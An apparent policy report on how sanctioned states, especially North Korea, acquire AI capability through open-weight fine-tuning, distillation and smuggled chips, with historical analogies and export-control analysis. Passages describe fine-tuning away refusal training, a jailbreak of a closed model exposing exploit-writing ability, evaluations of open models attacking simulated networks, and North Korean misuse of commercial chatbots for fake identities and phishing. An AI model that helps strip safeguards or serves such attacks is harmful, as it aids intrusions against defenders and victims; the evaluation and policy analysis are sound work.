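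But the shortages began before the oil blockade. In July 2025 the health minister said that only 30% of basic medicines were available, according to *Cubans question Biocubafarma's explanation attributing the lack of about 300 medicines* (2026) in CiberCuba, a news site critical of the government. That December, officials admitted to a "significant decrease" in national production and also blamed theft within the health service, according to 14ymedio's *Theft Within Cuba’s Public Health System Aggravates Drug Shortages* (2025). The blockade seems to have deepened an existing crisis, and more than a tenth of the population has emigrated since 2021, leaving fewer people to deal with it.

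Cuba's vaccine institutes have fared somewhat better than its makers of generic drugs. BioCubaFarma still exports biotechnology products, spends the income on production at home and has formed joint ventures in China, Vietnam and Russia. Foreign partners may sustain some of the research, as they did for the Elbrus engineers, but Cuban scientists will increasingly work on what those partners fund.

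### Why vaccines were easier to keep up than computers

The Cuban institutes could supply their whole market from a few plants, since three doses for each of 11 million people came to 33 million doses. The state was the only buyer. A Soviet chip factory would have needed far larger orders to reach a good yield, and each new generation of chips required more expensive equipment. IBM spread such costs over customers around the world.

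Vaccine technology also changes more slowly than computer technology. The yeast methods behind Cuba's hepatitis B vaccine were still good enough for Abdala decades later. By contrast, a Soviet engineer who had mastered System/360 by 1973 understood a machine that IBM had already replaced. A vaccine that is no better than a foreign one can still protect people who cannot get the foreign one.

The Soviet Union made nearly everything itself, which protected it from a complete cutoff of imports but left its computers with bad metals and unreliable chips. Cuba imported its materials and got good quality as long as it could pay. In 2021 foreign sympathisers had to donate syringes so that Cubans could get the vaccines their own scientists had made.

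Castro also helped Cuba by consistently protecting its biotechnology institutes through the worst years of the 1990s. Soviet leaders protected missile and bomb programs in the same way, but never computing as a whole. Cuba's present leaders still praise biotechnology but have put far more of the country's investment into hotels.

Two cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, but Cuba's decline since 2021 suggests that it may have been access to imports. The home market is about the same size, and vaccine-making has not suddenly sped up. The largest change is that Cuba can no longer pay for imports or get them delivered. Frontier AI resembles the Soviet computing case in that the technology changes quickly and needs a large market to pay for it. It also relies on imports, as Cuban biotechnology does. A modest model for a national language is more like a vaccine,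 because it can stay useful for years and the state can be its main customer.

### Early weather forecasting by computer

In 1950 a group in the United States made the first successful weather forecasts by computer, and several countries tried to turn the method into a daily service. The Japanese and British weather services both got their first computers in 1959. Japan began daily computer forecasts that year, but Britain did not until 1965, although it was richer and had far more wartime experience with computers.

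Japanese researchers had been ready for years to forecast by computer and lacked only a fast enough machine. Yang writes that the Asahi newspaper had been their largest sponsor and that they had made do with a slow electromechanical computer. British forecasters spent the 1950s borrowing time on other organizations' computers, including one built by a catering company. They had also chosen a more demanding mathematical model, which suited Atlantic weather better but strained the computers they could get. Reginald Sutcliffe, who headed the research program, feared that computers would take the joy out of forecasting. John Mason became director in 1965 and announced daily computer forecasts within a month, over the protests of staff who wanted another six to twelve months.

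By 1954 Sweden had the people, the computer and the sponsor it needed to forecast weather by computer. The government had planned to buy American computers, but built its own after the State Department signalled in 1948 that it would tightly control their export. In December 1953 the Swedish machine briefly became the fastest in the world. This was possible because engineers could still build a leading computer by hand from a few thousand vacuum tubes. The national weather service thought computer forecasting was too experimental, so the air force paid for it, at a cost that was small by military standards. The forecasts had their first real test in September 1954, during an exercise in which 45,000 troops needed to know where the wind would carry simulated nuclear fallout. The computer's forecasts were much better than those made by people.

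Sweden's lead in hardware did not last. Once the United States relaxed its export controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped destroy the Swedish computer industry. Sweden continued its weather forecasting, and in the 1970s it moved much of that work to a centre that it shared with other European countries.

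## Copying and adapting other countries' models

A state that cannot train a good model from scratch can download an open-weight model and adjust it, or train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Both methods avoid most of the cost of frontier training but depend on other developers to supply the original model.

### How a team adapts an open-weight model

A team first has to choose a model that its chips can hold. The parameters take up

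memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, but users can round each parameter to 4 bits with a small loss in quality. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips also need working memory for the text the model is reading and writing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

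Sixty-four H100s would cost $2.2 million at Colossus's price of about $35,000 per chip, or $3.2 million at smugglers' prices. They would draw about 90 kilowatts, which one diesel generator can supply. The weights would take 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, or a courier could carry them on a hard drive. Most jobs don't need a model this large. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single chip.

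The team then collects text in the local language or on the chosen subject, removes duplicates and errors, and sets some of the text aside for testing. This can be the slowest step for a language with few books or websites. If the original model performs very poorly in the language, the team continues pretraining it on the collected text. It then fine-tunes the model on example questions with good answers.

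Adjusting every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the software has to store extra numbers for each one. In 2021 researchers at Microsoft published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, with d rows and d columns, the adapted table is

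W′ = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The team trains only A and B, which contain 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% of the total. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined this method with 4-bit rounding and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one chip in about a day.

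Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions of dollars. A chip rented at $2 an hour costs less than $50 a day, so data, staff and repeated attempts probably account for much of that money. A small correction can teach a model vocabulary, a format or a specialised task, as in Ticino's translation model, but it does little to improve the model's general ability.

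Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer also cannot monitor or ban users who run the model on their own machines. Both features make such models useful to a government that wants help with hacking.

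### How distillation works

In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, produces training material for a weaker one, the student. Developers write a large set of questions and collect the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. They check the answers, for example by running any code or verifying the arithmetic, then discard the bad ones and train the student on the rest.

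An open-weight teacher gives the student more information than ordinary text does. Ordinary text shows only the word that its author chose, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. If the teacher assigns token i the probability qᵢ and the student assigns it pᵢ, the student's error is

error = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

After "The Indus is a", the teacher model might give "river" a probability of 0.7, "long" 0.2 and other words the rest, and the student model learns all of these at once. Closed models usually return only finished text, so developers train the student on that text as if a person had written it.

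Distillation can be very cheap if the model being trained already has a lot of knowledge. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $100. The resulting model followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's did. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations copied the original model's style much better than its knowledge. Reasoning seems to transfer better than knowledge. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, to improve six smaller open-weight models, some of which did well on difficult mathematics.

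American companies say that Chinese developers distil their models on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. In 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. The accusers have a commercial interest in stopping these competitors.

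If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would have cost $800,000 at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic then charged for its Opus models, a small price for training material of this quality. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power.

Developers of closed models can hide a model's reasoning, limit each account's queries, and monitor for suspicious use. These measures can also affect honest customers. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for undisclosed distillation safeguards and made them visible to users, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

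A small sanctioned state would struggle to open and pay for thousands of accounts unnoticed, but it could distil from an open-weight teacher model on its own chips. It would not reach the frontier this way, because a student model seldom surpasses its teacher across the board and can't be trained until the teacher exists. A state could also steal the weights of a closed model and avoid training altogether.

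### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. AISI got a similar result for hacking skills when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

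A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI found some of the largest improvements it has ever measured in closed models released in April 2026, and it cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar gains.

Kimi K3, released that July, had not caught up with the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, counting partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so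 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The evaluators also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the models their initial access. K3's one success therefore suggests it could break into a small, badly protected network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

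The comparison may overstate the closed models' lead. The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure their full ability. AISI also says that it probably underestimates open models slightly because it did not optimise its setup for them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs has few examples to learn from.

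Running an open model can be much cheaper than paying for a closed one. AISI calculated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did worse than the other three models on this test. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a state running the models on smuggled chips could not expect to match those prices.

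### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A state that wants a model of its own, perhaps for secrecy or to train engineers, can benefit from better methods even if its chips never improve. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is

compute needed = original compute ÷ aᵗ

Epoch AI's best-known estimate of a, based on pretraining data up to 2023, is 3, which is close to the halving every eight months that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Another estimate is 6. The researcher Aaron Scher estimated 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. The table applies these rates to GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 19 months on 1,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier.

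| Yearly improvement in methods | Reduction after three years | Compute needed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 weeks |
| 6 times | 216 times | 9 × 10²² FLOP | 3 days |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 hours |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4 minutes |

Nobody can train a general model as good as GPT-4 in four minutes on 1,000 chips, so the highest rate cannot hold for three years at this level of ability. Scher's range may be high because it measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes from their models' outputs.

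DeepSeek's V3 provides a check on the rate of 3. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, and for that gap the formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3^1.75, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used slightly more than that, but V3 also outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests. A rate of 3 therefore seems reasonable and perhaps a little low.

Hardware also gets cheaper. If computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.5 a year, or about 90 over three years. GPT-4's final run, which cost $40 million, would cost less than half a million dollars after three years. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a comparable case to cost single-digit millions. That figure is more realistic for a newcomer because it leaves room for experiments and mistakes.

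Training costs fell in older examples too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

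Better methods and cheaper chips help the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

performance = f(h(spending))

where h converts dollars into compute and f converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. Their improvement has an "access effect", because any given performance costs less, and a "performance effect", because any given budget buys a better model. A poor state gets the benefit of both, but so does a company that spends a hundred times as much, and it uses the savings to train something better.

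The length of the lag follows from the same rates. If the leader spends R times as much as the follower, and the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.5 times a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = log R ÷ log 4.5

For R = 100, the lag is about three years. Falling costs let more and more states train lagging models, which may well be useful to them. But the leader's spending grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so if the follower's budget stays the same, the lag grows by log 2.4 ÷ log 4.5 = 0.58 years, or seven months, every year.

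Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that a follower learns about new methods immediately. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders employ many of the best researchers and may keep their discoveries secret. But open publication and distillation help followers catch up, which partly explains how Chinese developers with fewer chips have stayed within months of the leaders.

A country that copies others' models can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add almost nothing. Translation of routine documents may be approaching a similar point. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, a small advantage can be worth a lot, and a three-year-old model may consistently lose to a current one.

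### How long controls can hold

The same fall in costs weakens attempts to keep a dangerous capability away from particular states. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models each actor as comparing the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors decide that the capability is worth having, so the governments trying to control it must stop more of them to keep the number who have it at a level they accept. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

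Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million to reproduce when it first appears and that this cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year.

| Years since it first appeared | Cost to reproduce | Cost if controls triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $67 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $3.3 million |

A government that values the capability at $10 million would acquire it after about a year and a half without controls, and about nine months later with them. One that values it at $1 billion would pay even the tripled price immediately. Sytsma therefore finds that such controls matter most to actors for whom the capability costs about as much as it is worth. He lists export controls and rules on cloud access among the tools that raise the cost, and expects them to cause only a limited delay.

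Whether the controls eventually fail depends on how fast the work of enforcing them grows compared with what governments can sustain. If each new actor needs its own team of investigators, that work grows as fast as the number of actors. The work of watching a few chip factories and cloud companies would grow more slowly, and Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose workload grows slowly. The controls do not have to fail in his framework, because policy can influence some of the conditions that failure requires. He would use the time the controls provide to protect the other inputs needed to cause harm with a model. This is more promising for biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory work, than for hacking, where a state needs little besides computers and a few capable people.

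Limits on the size of training runs face the same difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, explains that as algorithms improve, governments must keep lowering the compute limit to cover the same dangerous capabilities. Of the enforcement tasks the study examines, detecting hidden computing centres is the most likely to become impossible as the limit falls. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

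Controls can also push users towards models that nobody supervises. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people choose between supervised and unsupervised access when a policy changes their relative costs, including cases where the policy speeds up uncontrolled spread. For instance, if a government makes American models expensive or unreliable for a Pakistani university, the university has a reason to install a Chinese open-weight model instead.

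### How access can end

A state that depends on other countries' models can lose its supply of new ones. Most leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which release them for commercial reasons and under Chinese government rules. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence. A state already under sanctions may not care about the terms, however.

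The United States may also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association of smaller technology companies protested on behalf of 179 founders and members. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed systems would be single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the original statement.

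If developers stopped releasing model weights, copies already downloaded would fall a year further behind the frontier every year, apart from any improvements users made themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights and keep enough chips to run them, instead of relying on a website or cloud service that could close.

Access to a closed model can end much faster, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences for foreign users of two models, Fable and the more specialised Mythos. The Stimson Center reports that the order came on 12 June, the day Amazon told White House officials that someone had found a way around Fable's safety restrictions (a jailbreak). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the jailbreak exposed the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

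When Anthropic shut off Mythos and Fable, businesses that used them through the large cloud platforms lost access too. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos without a licence. Fable returned with tighter restrictions.

Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Previous controls had covered chips or the transfer of model weights, and American law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software as an export. The order had no published criteria and at first did not exempt allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

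Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode was not an aberration, even though most access came back within weeks and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. They reason that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. A June 2026 executive order also set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. They admit that their argument rests mainly on one case, but that case shows that a government can cut off foreign users within days.

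Commercial pressure could also cause a poor country to lose access to the newest models, without any government ordering it. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that running the best models takes so much computing power that serving one group of customers leaves less for another, unlike ordinary software, which costs little to sell to one more user. When capacity is short, a company has reason to favour its richest customers.

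### What Woodward and Rogoyski think is within reach

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for states with little or no existing AI capability, and that the gap is more likely to widen than to close. They mention money, gigawatts of power and a research workforce that such a state lacks and cannot hire. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs work on emerging risks there, expects even emerging powers to fall further behind the United States and China because none of them has the full combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy.

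Even Britain, which has strong universities and has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing, is not trying to match the leaders. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski think a state can buy a set of more limited capabilities for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

| Capability | What the state gets | Rough cost |
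|---|---|---|
| Inference at home | its own machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | legal power over the data that trains and passes through the models, and the right to audit them | modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| National models | open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and needs | single-digit millions of dollars per model |
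| Testing and skilled staff | people who can judge, adapt and operate the models | tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Woodward and Rogoyski wrote mainly for countries that can buy chips legally. Many weak states could still afford these amounts. North Korea might spare $150 million a year for AI from stolen cryptocurrency, which would pay for a modest version of the whole list if the country could find the chips and staff. The cost of running models at home is especially uncertain for an embargoed state because it depends on smugglers' prices.

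Woodward and Rogoyski think a lagging model is only partly sufficient for defending computer networks. It can sort security alerts, review code and decide which repairs are most urgent. But it is less likely to find the flaws that a frontier model would find first, and attackers can use jailbroken closed models as well as open ones. Defenders still need ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and controlling passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski consider these a better use of a poor government's money than training a model.

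An attacker can use a less capable model, because it can choose weakly defended targets and try again after a failure. Evaluators recorded one success in ten attempts for Kimi K3, which could be enough for a hacking unit with a list of badly protected companies, if the unit can first get into their networks.

States with equal access to a model's weights can still differ in their ability to use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, assumes in its basic version that everyone can use published weights immediately, but acknowledges that differences in compute, expertise, language and licensing can keep users unequal. For weak states, the cost of skilled staff may be the hardest to sustain, because a government can pay once for chips and a fine-tuned model but has to pay engineers every year and persuade them to stay.

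## What North Korea has built

North Korea has the smallest economy of the six states compared at the start, and it cannot legally import AI chips. If it has a working AI program, richer sanctioned states could have one too. Outsiders have only partial evidence about the program, and its reliability varies. State media announce successes that nobody abroad can test. Journal papers are more reliable, though they contain only what the researchers chose to include. Foreign AI and security companies sometimes observe North Korean users directly but rarely publish the data behind their conclusions.

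### Institutes and companies

North Korean AI research dates back to the 1990s, according to 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on the country. The best-known early product was Eunbyul ("Silver Star"), a 1998 program that played Go. North Korean Go software won several international competitions, and the people who led its development now apparently work in defence science, according to Choi Hyun-kyu of KISTI, a South Korean institute for scientific information. The South Korean business newspaper Money Today (머니투데이) reported his May 2026 talk in *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026). 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) lists papers on using neural networks to forecast air pollution and droughts and to monitor vibration in hydroelectric turbines.

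The government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and moved it into a new Ministry of Information Industry in 2021. According to 38 North, rivalry between agencies had held the work back before the move, much as it did in Soviet computing. Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang opened a centre for speech recognition, translation and data analysis in 2014, and many other universities have started AI programs since 2018.

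The university's AI institute has become the most visible part of the program. In June 2025 the university announced on its website that the institute aims to use GPT technology to replace even intellectual labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*.

A few North Korean companies sell AI products. One, with several dozen researchers, launched two smartphones in 2020 that it said could recognise fingerprints, voices, faces and text. Another sells security cameras that it says use neural networks, and claims to have partners in more than 20 countries. These claims come from the companies' own advertising.

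### Choosing and training an elite

North Korea selects children who are good at mathematics, teaches them in special schools and sends the best to a few universities in Pyongyang. In 2019 its team came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a team from Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. Foreign judges marked both contests, so these results are better evidence of talent than anything in state media. But the Olympiad's organisers disqualified North Korea in 1991 and 2010 on suspicion of cheating.

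Contests reward solving short problems with little equipment, which is poor preparation for keeping a large cluster running. AI research also competes with hacking for talented graduates, and hacking earns hard currency. In August 2024, the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state research institute, estimated the North's cyber workforce at about 8,400 people.

Students at Kim Il Sung University study ChatGPT, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025), which describes state media images of the teaching material. The images don't show how much students use the chatbot. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025), South Korean professor Park Min-ju infers that hackers and other elite IT staff are highly likely to train with it under supervision, but no outsider has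 watched such training.

Some engineers may be learning from foreign employers. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes remote IT workers who seek jobs at AI companies to gain experience and sometimes steal technology. One of them interviewed with an AI organisation and heard the same day from about 20 other companies with AI roles to fill, though this account rests on one investigator's unpublished notes. If many such workers pass on what they learn, North Korea gets some of the tacit knowledge that a closed border keeps out. The paper also mentions a new military intelligence unit for AI, Research Center 227, without giving a source.

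### Papers and foreign co-authors

38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* counted 161 papers that might involve AI, published by North Korean researchers from 2017 to 2023 in the international journals and conferences covered by one large database. That put the country 145th of 160, near Togo and Swaziland. China published about 860,000. The count is based on a search for about 800 technical terms, which probably overcounts because some of the terms describe ordinary statistics. The search also misses North Korea's domestic journals, where much of the work appears.

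The United Nations suspended nearly all scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, in Resolution 2321. The papers nevertheless have co-authors from at least 12 countries. Chinese researchers co-wrote about 70 of them, and some of their universities are on an American trade blacklist because of the universities' links to the Chinese army.

A foreign co-author on a North Korean paper does not prove a breach of sanctions. In 2017 two North Koreans, a Chinese professor and a scholar in Detroit published a method for controlling electric motors in industrial robots. The same four had published a similar paper in 2016, funded by the same grants, so they may have finished the work before the ban. That explanation is less plausible for a 2019 paper on recognising printed Chinese characters, written by two researchers in Pyongyang and one at the South Korean campus of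 George Mason University, an American institution. 38 North found no sign that any of the collaborations had a direct military purpose.

One domestic paper had a possible military purpose. In 2022 two North Koreans described a battle simulation that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The score depended on whether the software won, the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and the share of the battle it survived. They cited Chinese work on simulated air combat. They did not describe the simulated battlefield, and the paper's title refers to a combat game, so the work may be far from military use.

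### Researchers sent to Russia

Russia is the most open about working with North Korea. The two countries agreed in a June 2024 treaty to cooperate in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. In July 2025 Kim Kwang Hyok, who heads Kim Il Sung University's AI institute, told a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan that it was sending students, trainees and researchers to Russia and other countries. As an official he has reason to exaggerate, but he also admitted that sanctions made cooperation difficult, KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia* reports. He did not say how many people had gone or what they studied.

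Russia can teach mathematics and programming better than it can supply equipment. Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, points out in RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* that Russia depends on imported GPUs. China is therefore the more useful partner for hardware. Russia voted for the 2016 ban on scientific cooperation but in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions, so the Security Council is unlikely to investigate.

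### The chips named in North Korean papers

Scientists often state which chips they used for an experiment, and INSS has searched North Korean papers for this information. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on South Korean news coverage, summarises studies that INSS published in November 2025 and June 2026.

The June study, which covered papers from 2023 to 2026, lists Nvidia's RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, and Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a smartphone processor also from 2016. Much of the press, including Parameter, named the chip in the November study as a "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so someone probably swapped two digits in "2070". INSS thinks the chips came second-hand or through other countries. It found evidence in the papers of research-institute servers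 and consumer graphics cards, but not of large AI infrastructure.

An H100 does training arithmetic roughly fifty times as fast as a P100. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 24 hours on eight H100s, would therefore take at least seven weeks on eight P100s. A well-equipped North Korean laboratory could train a language model that would have been impressive in 2019.

North Korea may have more or better hardware than the papers describe. An engineer with smuggled H100s would have good reason not to mention them, and a military laboratory would probably not publish. Some of the chips the papers describe may also be outside North Korea, since a paper with a Chinese co-author could describe a machine in China.

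The old chips are good enough for the face recognition, speech synthesis, accent recognition and video object tracking that INSS found. INSS takes the phone processor as a sign that researchers are moving from servers to small devices. A chip that runs face recognition in a phone could also run it in a camera or a drone.

Choi found papers on almost every part of the economy. One team said it had cut weather forecasting errors by 20 to 30%. Others worked on identifying crop pests and diagnosing lung disease, and some schools have a system that uses pupils' faces to judge their emotions and attention in class. Choi warned that the performance figures need checking. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* identifies surveillance as the main concern, and a state with cameras and identity photographs can do that without a frontier model.

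### The Fountain of Wisdom

In October 2026 Kim Il Sung University's AI institute and a Pyongyang software company showed a chatbot called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" at a national technology exhibition. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English and translates between languages, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. State television showed the chatbot on 17 November, and 38 North analysed the footage.

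The chatbot has two barriers against unwanted questions. A classifier, a smaller program, sorts each question by type before it reaches the main model. An on-screen notice also tells users, "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions", and holds them responsible for any misuse. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes 38 North's view that the warning suggests the model can discuss much more than science.

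A banner at the exhibition advertised the development of an "our style" AI model, a phrase that North Korea uses for home-grown products. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists several ways the developers could have made it. They could have trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned a foreign one, connected one to a library of approved documents, or given instructions to an unmodified foreign model. Television footage would not show which method they used. Outsiders cannot question the chatbot, and its makers have not disclosed its size, training data or hardware.

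38 North thinks an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen is more likely than one built entirely in North Korea. The political filter fits that explanation, because a foreign model's training data would include a great deal that the government forbids, but a North Korean model trained on foreign text would need the same filter. The stronger argument is the computing required. Google has published a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a P100 usually has 16 gigabytes of memory. A university could therefore run a fairly capable chatbot for a few users on a chip it already has, while training an equally good model would take far more computing than any North Korean paper has described.

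Choi had said in May that the same institute was developing a system called Ryongma 1.0, modelled on ChatGPT. The institute's translation program, also called Ryongma, has been on North Korean phones since 2021 and covers seven foreign languages. Nobody outside the country seems to know whether Ryongma 1.0 and Fountain of Wisdom are the same project. 38 North expects that the chatbot runs on a closed network, where the authorities can control what users see. It adds that the lack of large data centres could keep North Korea from deploying the most advanced models.

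### Drones, rockets and missiles

In March 2025, Kim Jong Un inspected attack drones said to use AI, and the ruling party made such drones a priority at its congress in February 2026. In May, state media claimed the first use of AI in a missile, reporting a test of a tactical cruise missile's "AI-guided hit accuracy", according to The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026). In October, the army demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles.

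Nearly all of this information comes from state media. Photographs can confirm that a drone exists and hit something, but they cannot show whether software or a human operator steered it. The label "AI" is also weak evidence that a missile is advanced, since American cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures of the target since the 1980s. A missile that recognises its target needs someone to find the target first, and North Korea has few satellites or aircraft that could do so.

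The claims are still plausible. Software that follows an object in a video image can run on a phone processor, and North Korean papers describe both the software and the processor. North Korean soldiers have also fought for Russia, where they saw drones and jamming used on a large scale. In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the political scientist Kim Sang-bae cites a group of governments monitoring the sanctions, which found in 2025 that Russia had supplied North Korea with electronic warfare equipment and short-range air defences since November 2024. North Korea would learn from this equipment what its drones have to survive, but the equipment is not AI.

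### Hackers and other people's models

The best evidence of North Korean AI use concerns foreign commercial models, because the companies that run them can see the accounts. In 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean IT workers had used Claude to invent identities, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. OpenAI had banned suspected North Korean accounts used to write false résumés and cover letters. Fortune (2025) also reports that the South Korean security company Genians found hackers using ChatGPT in a phishing campaign that impersonated a South Korean military address to deceive journalists, researchers and human rights activists. Genians could not say how many victims the hackers had breached.

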